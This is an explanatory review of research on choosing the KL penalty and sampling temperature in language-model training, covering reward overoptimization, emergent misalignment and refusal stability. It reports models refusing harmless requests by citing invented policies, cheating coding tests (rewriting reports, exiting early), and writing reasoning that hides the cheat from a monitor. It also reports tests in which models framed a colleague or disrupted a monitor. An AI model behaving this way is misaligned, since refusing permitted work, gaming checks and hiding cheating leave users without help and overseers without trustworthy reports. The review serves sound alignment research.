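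The expression also shows why improving the reward model can partly replace raising β, and vice versa. Halving every error has the same effect on exp(N/β) as doubling β, but doubling β also holds back the answers that deserve their high scores. One way to reduce errors is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the aligned model's expected gold reward then approaches the value it would have under the average of all such reward models, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number averaged. If the models' errors cancel out, that limit equals the value obtained by aligning to the gold reward itself. If the models share a bias, perhaps because they all started from the same base model, averaging preserves it and a search that uses the averaged score inherits it.

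Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the formula for this gap, because their experiments measured only gains on a single reward. The results do suggest that practice differs somewhat from theory. On summarisation and on safety training, three common training methods fell well short of the best reward possible at each KL divergence, even after an extensive hyperparameter sweep. Taking the best of many answers came close to that limit, but at the high end it required almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

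Their method could help a team choose β before training. The expected gain in gold reward equals a covariance over the reference model's answers, so the team can sample those answers, score them with both the proxy and a more trusted measure, and estimate the gain for each β. In their tests with a single reward, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, though the estimates converged more slowly at low β.

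Rare exploits also do the most harm when β is low. If exploits made up only one in 100,000 of the reference model's answers in the three-answer example, 1,000 samples would have a 99% chance of containing none. The estimated gold reward at β = 0.1 would then be almost 1, but the optimal model would give exploits about 69% of the time and its gold reward would be about −0.4.

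## Controlled experiments: sweeping the KL penalty against a trusted judge

To see how β affects real training, researchers need the gold reward at every stage of a run, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers, and most later sweeps of β copy their design.

Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model, usually one of 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time while the gold model scored its answers.

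They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which leaves the model alone and returns the highest-scoring of n answers. Both led to overoptimization.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold reward, in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method:

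- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

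The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·exp(a/b − 1).

The numbers in this example and the table below are invented. Suppose best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.2. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the table uses a = 0.6 with two values of b.

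| KL divergence | Gain with b = 0.2 | Gain with b = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.71 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 2.32 |
| 245 | 0.78 | 2.50 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 2.41 |

With b = 0.2, the peak is at a divergence of about 55, and by 400 the gain has almost vanished. Lowering b by a fifth moves the peak to about 245. In the real reinforcement learning experiments, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A better reward model can therefore raise the best divergence substantially, so a team that replaces its reward model should tune β again.

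The size of the language model mattered much less. Models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence when the researchers optimised them against the same proxy. This suggests that a sweep on a small model can guide the training of a larger one, though two sizes are limited evidence. Results don't carry over between methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

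### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran these experiments with β = 0, then repeated the reinforcement learning with several penalties and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It made the gold reward level off sooner, which the researchers compare to stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

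If this holds generally, β and the length of training are two ways to choose a point on the same curve. A penalty would still help a team that can't measure the gold reward during training, because the model's divergence would level off instead of continuing to grow. But the team would need gold scores to choose a β that makes it level off near the peak. A search that compared proxy rewards at equal divergence would wrongly rate the penalty as an improvement, because the gold reward would be no higher.

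Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters, most of which they left at default values. Their training algorithm also discourages each update from moving far from the model's recent version, which slows drift even when β is zero. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

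In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep with AI judges, which are language models that read an answer and score it from 0 to 9. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model of 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, and used those predictions to train a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. They tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at all five.

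Even the highest of these values may have been too weak to help. The training algorithm rescales scores so that one unit is the standard deviation among the answers sampled for a prompt. At β = 0.1, the optimal model still overwhelmingly favours an answer that scores one unit higher. A much higher β might have prevented the hacking, though perhaps by preventing most of the learning.

β made more difference in a sweep by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, and tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2. Larger values kept the model closer to its starting point but limited how much it could learn. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. The researchers chose β by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary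 to a human-written one. The best value was 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model of similar size.

Even with the chosen β, Pythia's win rate fell to 21% by the end of training, after rising from 16% before reinforcement learning to a peak of 56%. If β worked just like early stopping, some value should have made the win rate settle near 56%. That value may lie between 0.01 and 0.1, where the sweep tested nothing, or the equivalence may not hold for this model. In either case, a search over β should also choose among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

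Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, a method that limits which answers the model learns from. The basic training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of the rest. If the reward model scores an answer on the wrong side of the average, training changes its probability in the wrong direction. For each answer, SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer to the other side. The size of this change is Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖, where A is the answer's score minus the average, h is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ is the average representation for the prompt. The method multiplies each update by 1 − ε/Δ, which shrinks the update for answers that would switch sides easily and reverses it when Δ is less than ε.

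With SignCert-PO, Pythia finished with a 60% win rate. The method still needed a KL penalty, because the gold reward also collapsed at β = 0.001. It also adds a sensitive setting, the fraction of answers whose updates it reverses. Reversing 10% gave a win rate of 20%, no better than ordinary training, while reversing 40% gave 60%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training with a well-chosen β.

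Improving the reward model helped about as much. With five times as many preference comparisons, ordinary training of Pythia reached a final win rate of 63%. Updating the reward model on the language model's latest answers during training raised the final win rate from 21% to 58%, though only in a single run. The curves of Gao and colleagues predict that, if a and b stay the same after each update, dividing training into k equal stages with a fresh reward model for each adds b·d·log k to the gold reward.

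A team can also change the penalty during training. One way is to periodically replace the reference model with the current model, so that the penalty measures drift from a more recent point. If training converges in each round, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. After i rounds, the result is therefore the same as the optimal model for the original reference model and a coefficient of β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference model with lowering β to β/i on a schedule, using Pythia 1B. The schedule worked notably better than a fixed β, but not as well as resetting the reference model.

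The two routes have the same theoretical optimum, so the difference must come from the path training takes. According to the paper, each reset keeps the model close to the region where the reward model has just proved reliable. This conflicts with a simple reading of Gao and colleagues' result, in which only the model's distance from its starting point matters. A search over a single fixed β would miss the better method.

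### Training directly on preferences

Direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the separate reward model. They rearrange the exact solution of the RLHF objective to express the reward in terms of the language model, as r = β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so training can directly adjust the language model to give a higher implied reward to the answers people preferred.

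Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit task, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 served as the trusted judge. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. At low β, most runs of the largest model did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

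Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which is essentially their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data support a peak in win rate but don't determine the exact formula.

The size of the language model affected overoptimization, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO. One likely reason is that a direct alignment model serves as its own reward model, so a larger model is also a better reward model.

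Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training statistics could identify the good runs. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones predicted win rate well. These statistics are the easiest to collect, but they would give an automated search little information for choosing β.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

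Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold reward, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In it, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the expected gain in gold reward is at most

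σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

One term in the minimum comes from the limit on KL divergence, and the other from the limited data. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and selecting it produces a divergence of about log n, so a divergence of K allows a gain of about σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the remaining answers, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of the 2pM.

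The divergence budget should therefore grow roughly with log(pM). If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the data support a divergence of about 8.7 and a gain of at most 4.2σ. With ten times as many comparisons, these figures rise to 11.0 and 4.7σ, so the maximum gain increases by only about 12%. Raising the divergence much further risks overoptimization for no benefit.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they increased n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preference labels had no noise. Curves based on M or √M fitted much worse, but one based on log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two logarithmic curves have almost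 the same shape over this range, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root.

The tests covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of finished answers that approximates the exact RLHF solution. They don't justify applying the budget to reinforcement learning, which needs more divergence for the same gain. Ono and colleagues trained their Pythia reward model on 116,000 comparisons, for which the formula gives a budget of at most about 12. In their reinforcement learning runs with β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100.

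### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) is one of the recipes that train on automatically checked answers without a KL penalty. It is meant for models that reason at length before answering, and it drops the penalty on the grounds that such a model may need to move far from its starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, it also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Liu and colleagues also set β to zero when they trained judges by comparing the judges' scores with the gold judge's, because a penalty did not improve performance.

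A low β is much less dangerous with this kind of reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as β approaches zero, the optimal model approaches the starting model with the wrong answers filtered out. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time, and right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The optimal model is right 40% of the time at β = 1, 93% at β = 0.25 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. The right answers stay in the same proportions to each other, so no answer gains from an inflated score as long as the checker is accurate.

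Setting β to zero is different from making it very small. At zero, every model that gives only accepted answers earns the maximum reward, even one that passes every check by exploiting a flaw in the checker. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are right and another 0.1% are wrong but pass because of such a flaw. With a tiny positive β, the optimal model exploits the flaw in 0.5% of its answers. With β = 0, the objective doesn't limit how often the model exploits the flaw, and the result depends on which answers training happens to reinforce.

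*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge when the reward is learned. The penalty limits how far the model can move but does not correct errors in the proxy, so the paper recommends correcting the reward instead. The results of Gao and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues support this view, since the penalty did not improve the gold reward in either study. But Pythia's gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001, which suggests that teams with a weak learned reward model still need the hedge. The reasons given for dropping the penalty also concern performance on the trained task, so they do not show that a model without it is equally safe in other respects.

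### Choosing β by the gold score

In the earlier table with b = 0.2, a search that ranked values of β by proxy reward would tend to select low ones and could push the divergence to 400, where almost none of the gain is left. Ranking by gold reward would instead select a β that gives a divergence near 55. This is practical because the gold judge only has to score a sample of answers from each candidate, whereas training would need a score for every answer.

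Once the gold score is used to choose settings, it no longer provides independent evidence about the winner. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on their evaluation prompts, which can inflate the reported results. They therefore had other judges compare the finished Pythia models. With Gemma 3 27B, a Google model unrelated to the others in the experiment, as the judge, SignCert-PO's win rate fell from 60% to 44% and that of ordinary training fell from 21% to 13%. GPT-4.1 Nano gave higher figures for both, 79% and 29%. The ranking stayed the same, so SignCert-PO's lead was not just a product of tuning to one judge, but the win rates depended heavily on the judge.

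Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained their Llama model with a judge that reasons before scoring. They had taught this judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. This time the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, which looked like a success.

When the researchers read 100 of the model's answers, they found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request, claimed that it broke a platform policy the model had invented, and praised its own refusal. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model declined, citing a made-up rule against writing essays, and the gold judge's reasoning ended with a score of 9 out of 9.

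A search that maximised the gold score would have chosen this model over earlier, more useful versions. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still failed to detect it, as did a second judge. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

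Checking the training judges in advance would not have given a warning. On a fixed set of answers, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge from the KL sweep did. Yet the gold score fell when the model was trained against the larger judge and rose sharply when it was trained against the smaller one. Liu and colleagues report a KL sweep only for the larger judge, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented the trick. It might have, because the starting model would rarely invent a policy to refuse a harmless request, and a model that always does so has moved far from it.

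Sweeps like these can find the best β for a particular gold judge, but they can't reveal harms that the judge misses. In this case two strong AI judges rated the answers highly, but a simple count of refusals on harmless requests would have exposed the problem.

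## Controlled experiments: the KL penalty and behaviour the reward does not score

KL sweeps scored by a gold reward show how β affects answers that a judge can grade. Changing β can also alter behaviour that neither the proxy nor the gold reward scores. For example, it may affect whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes what the model is doing, or whether training on one task makes the model misbehave on others. These properties don't always improve together, so a search that tunes β to improve one can make another worse.

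Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. The term comes from a 2025 experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. Anthropic later reported a similar effect in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and reported their work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026).

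### Cheating on coding tests

The researchers chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and left open three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to read "passed". The researchers described these cheats in the system prompt and told the model not to use them, but passing the tests earned most of the reward whether or not the model cheated.

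They trained four models at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02: Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. All four learned to cheat at most values of β, though in one Olmo 32B run the model later stopped cheating. In a wider sweep on Olmo 32B, up to β = 0.1, lower values led the model to cheat sooner.

The team then tested the models for misbehaviour outside coding. Most of the misalignment came from two tests, one of whether a model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would disrupt a system that monitors it. The study gives these rates for its most misaligned runs:

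| Model | β | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference for Olmo 7B, but the researchers saw more misalignment in Olmo 32B without it. In the wider sweep, the overall rate with one prompt wording was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1.

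Chance could account for much of that gap. Two Olmo 7B runs at β = 0 that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, though in these separate runs the models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead of the prompt. The comparison with honest training is also flawed, because the control runs, in which the cheats did not work, used β = 0.02. Comparing them with a cheating run at β = 0 mixes the effect of cheating with that of removing the penalty.

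### Reasoning that leaves out the cheat

β had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. At β = 0, Olmo 32B usually described the cheat before using it. At β = 0.02, it more often worked through the problem as if trying to solve it, then submitted a cheat. Olmo 7B showed the same pattern and cheated at similar rates at both values.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that cheats without reasoning about it may have memorised a trick instead of learning a general willingness to cheat, which would explain why Olmo 32B misbehaved less elsewhere. The Olmo 7B results don't fit this explanation well, because that model's reasoning became less faithful while its overall misalignment stayed the same. The researchers decline to claim that a KL penalty makes reasoning unfaithful in general, since they compared only two pairs of runs and did not repeat them with other seeds.

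In a June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo 32B, and the penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5 32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

This probably happens because the penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning, while most of the reward depends only on the tests. If a cheat works whether or not the reasoning mentions it, mentioning it doesn't increase the reward. No added reward then offsets the penalty for writing sentences that the reference model would rarely write, such as a plan to break the rules in the prompt.

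Still, the penalty doesn't always favour silent cheating, because a cheat that follows honest-looking reasoning is also unlikely under the reference model. In the exact solution, equally rewarded answers keep their original relative frequencies. Suppose the reference model cheats silently in one answer in 5,000 and openly in one in 20,000. Optimisation raises both frequencies by the same factor, so 80% of the optimal model's cheats are silent. If the two frequencies were reversed, 80% would be open. Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective favours neither kind.

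Two further experiments partly support this explanation. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the submitted code, unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, so pressure on the reasoning tokens seems to be only part of the cause. When unfaithful reasoning instead triggered a deduction of 0.5 from the reward, compared with 4 for passing the tests, the reasoning became almost entirely faithful. But the same AI judge applied the deduction and measured faithfulness, so the second result may overstate the improvement.

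Setting β to zero doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters without a KL term. They rewarded behaviour that contradicted the instructions, such as exceeding a word limit, preferring answers from Google's Gemini regardless of quality, or writing code that passed some tests but not all. An AI monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating answers on average. On the word-limit task, models could write three times the permitted length while reasoning about how to stay within it.

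### Which β a search would choose

Suppose a team measures cheating by counting how often a model's reasoning admits to it. In an invented example, the model cheats on 90% of problems at both β = 0 and β = 0.02, but its reasoning admits to this in 80% of those cases at β = 0 and 10% at β = 0.02. The team would count admissions on 72% of problems at β = 0 and 9% at β = 0.02. A search that minimised this count would pick β = 0.02. The measured rate would be seven-eighths lower, but the model would cheat just as often and the cheating would be harder to catch.

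A search that maximised faithful reasoning would pick β = 0, but this could increase misalignment elsewhere. In the follow-up, models that reasoned openly about cheating had about three times the misalignment rate of those that did not. This held both for models trained without the KL penalty and for those trained with both the penalty and the deduction for unfaithful reasoning. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because a model that doesn't write down its aims is harder to identify as misaligned.

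Checking the submitted code for cheats would avoid relying on the model's description of its own behaviour. The UK AISI researchers could do this because they had planted the three cheats. A team that doesn't know how its tests can fail has no list of cheats to check for and must rely more on the model's reasoning, so it has a stronger reason not to tune β on signs of cheating in that reasoning. Searches with several safety constraints could guard against part of this problem, but only if β doesn't distort the measurements used for those constraints.

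Models can learn to cheat openly without becoming broadly misaligned. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B without a KL penalty on a more varied set of coding tasks. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, yet they showed almost no misalignment beyond cheating. The models also had to discover the cheats themselves, so β is only one of several differences from the UK AISI experiments. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that β = 0 will cause broad misalignment in another training setup.

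### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face a related problem, because a customer's narrow dataset may make a model broadly harmful. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that a provider could apply during fine-tuning:

- a KL penalty towards the original, safe model
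- a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations
- steering the model towards an "evil" direction during training, so that its weights have less need to move that way
- a system prompt that tells the model to be evil during training, for a similar reason
- mixing in examples of good behaviour

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. An AI judge then scored answers to general questions, and to questions from the training domain to see whether the model had learned what the dataset taught. Harmful advice stands in here for any unusual behaviour that a customer might want to train. The penalty enters as loss = prediction error + β · KL, with the divergence computed on the customer's own data. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

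| β | Code: general misalignment | Legal: general misalignment | Medical: general misalignment | Security: general misalignment | Taught behaviour, average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
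| 1.0 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |

A search that minimised general misalignment would choose a KL penalty of 0.3 or 1.0, but the model then learns little of what the customer wanted. A search that maximised the taught behaviour would choose 0.01, which barely reduces misalignment on three of the four datasets. The researchers chose 0.1 by hand as a compromise.

The best value also depends on the dataset. On code, β = 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and left the taught behaviour almost intact, at 50% compared with 52%. On legal advice, none of the five values did both. At 0.03 general misalignment was still 18%, and at 0.1 the taught behaviour fell from 23% to 9%. A provider that tuned β on one customer's data could easily choose a poor value for the next customer's.

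Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks at β = 0.1. In one, they changed the meanings of arithmetic operators, for example by swapping plus and times so that "4 + 2" equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, no better than before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalty did no harm. The model could also still learn to answer questions in Faroese, with accuracy rising from zero to 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

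Judging by the formula, the penalty should not completely prevent a model from learning the altered operators. If the prediction error and the divergence are averaged over the same tokens, a model that minimises the loss at β = 0.1 should still give each taught token a probability of about 90% or more. The failure may therefore be partly due to the length of training or to how the code adds up the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that widely used libraries for reinforcement learning compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly, so the same nominal β may have different effects in different studies.

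In a small reinforcement learning experiment on school mathematics, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 66% to 91% accuracy without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it reached 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1.0, the last of which was below its accuracy before training. The experiment did not measure emergent misalignment, so it shows only how the penalty reduced accuracy.

Kaczér and colleagues preferred mixing in good examples, chosen because a misaligned model assigns them a much lower probability than an aligned one does. Adding 5% of such data, about 270 examples, cut general misalignment in the smaller model by 94% on average and preserved the taught behaviour. In the larger model, the KL penalty left less general misalignment than this method on three of the four datasets, but it again suppressed much of the taught behaviour. Each figure for the four harmful datasets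 comes from a single run, and the team reports results on the same general questions it used to choose β = 0.1.

### Applying the penalty to separate data

A KL penalty may interfere less with learning if it is applied to data from outside the training task. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions. Their KL penalty compared the new model with the original only on about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers from outside the training task, so it did not directly penalise changes to the medical answers.

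This simple penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best trade-off of the seven methods compared. The penalty did better than several more complex techniques, such as restricting weight updates to directions that should preserve safety. Adding the 300 examples to the training data did not improve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The penalty probably gets more out of each example because it preserves the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary training only raises the probability of the token that appears in the example.

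No method removed the trade-off. Strengthening the protection improved alignment on general questions but reduced how much of the intended behaviour the model learned.

The penalty's advantage was less clear in a second experiment. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors, using data in which any answer a user proposed was correct. The model's mathematics improved, but it also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. To counter this, the researchers used examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty helped, but the best result came from a more complex method that removes the part of each training update that conflicts with those examples. The error bars were wide, even with six seeds per method.

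The choice of alignment data also mattered. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when that data included examples on the topic. A team that tuned β using a test about capital cities could conclude that the problem had gone while the model still agreed with false arithmetic.

### Training length and learning rate

Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate can also reduce emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In 71% of cases, stopping early avoided emergent misalignment entirely and kept 93% of task performance on average. For GPT-4o, where the researchers had no access to checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

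The timing of a KL penalty may matter too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty that weakens during training and is meant to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Both the timing and the strength of the penalty affect how well it prevents this and how much of the task the model learns.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, but none gave meaningfully better alignment at the same or a lower loss. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, because the loss can keep falling after task performance has levelled off. A search that chose the checkpoint with the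 lowest training loss would tend to pick one of the most misaligned, even when an earlier checkpoint did the task almost as well.

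## Controlled experiments: sampling temperature and refusals

A search can try many temperatures with little compute. The choice of temperature affects refusals because the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model declines.

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and has two candidate openings, "I'm sorry" with a raw score of 5 and "Sure" with a raw score of 2. The softmax formula gives "Sure" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(3/T)) at temperature T. That is 0.25% at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1 and 11.9% at 1.5, which is about 48 times the probability at 0.5.

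If the scores are reversed, as they might be for a request the model usually grants, the same percentages give the chance of a refusal. A higher temperature therefore moves both kinds of prompt towards an even split between refusals and answers. This makes the model less consistent, but it raises the overall rate of unsafe answers only if more prompts start on the refusing side.

Real refusals can be nearly as uniform as in this example. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5 7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". But a model can also refuse without using its usual opening. At a temperature of 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's answers to prompts it normally refused departed from the usual opening within four tokens, yet about 93% were still refusals.

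### Average unsafe rate and decision instability

Two measures of refusal behaviour are easy to confuse. The average unsafe rate is the share of all answers that are unsafe. Decision instability is the share of prompts on which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.

To see how they can diverge, suppose a team draws five answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. The model always refuses 80 of the prompts. On another 10, the refusing opening leads the complying one by 3 points, and on the last 10 it trails by 3 points.

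| Temperature | Average unsafe rate | Prompts with mixed decisions | Prompts with at least one unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 9.4% | 14.7% |

The average does not change, because the extra unsafe answers on one group of prompts cancel out the extra refusals on the other. A search that ranked temperatures by the average would rank all three equally.

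Work on open models in 2023 found that safety measured at default sampling settings did not carry over to other settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much decisions on individual prompts shift, giving 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in total. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

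Comparing only the five answers at the same temperature separates the effect of the seed from that of the temperature. These are the shares of prompts whose label flipped between seeds:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

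Flips can occur even at T = 0, where the model always takes its highest-scoring token. Small rounding differences on the graphics processors can change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then differs.

Some flips are between partial compliance and another label, so not every flip is a safety failure. The average flip rate across the models is 24.9%, but it drops to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Stability also varies a lot by topic. For Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label), while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were.

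The judge also adds noise. Larsen had a second judge label answers from two of the models, and counting only the answers on which both judges agreed cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether refusals change when a server processes several requests together. A closer check of 63 candidate flips found that only 17 were genuine, which gave a corrected rate of 0.16%. Even allowing for judge error, this effect is far smaller than the one Larsen found for temperature.

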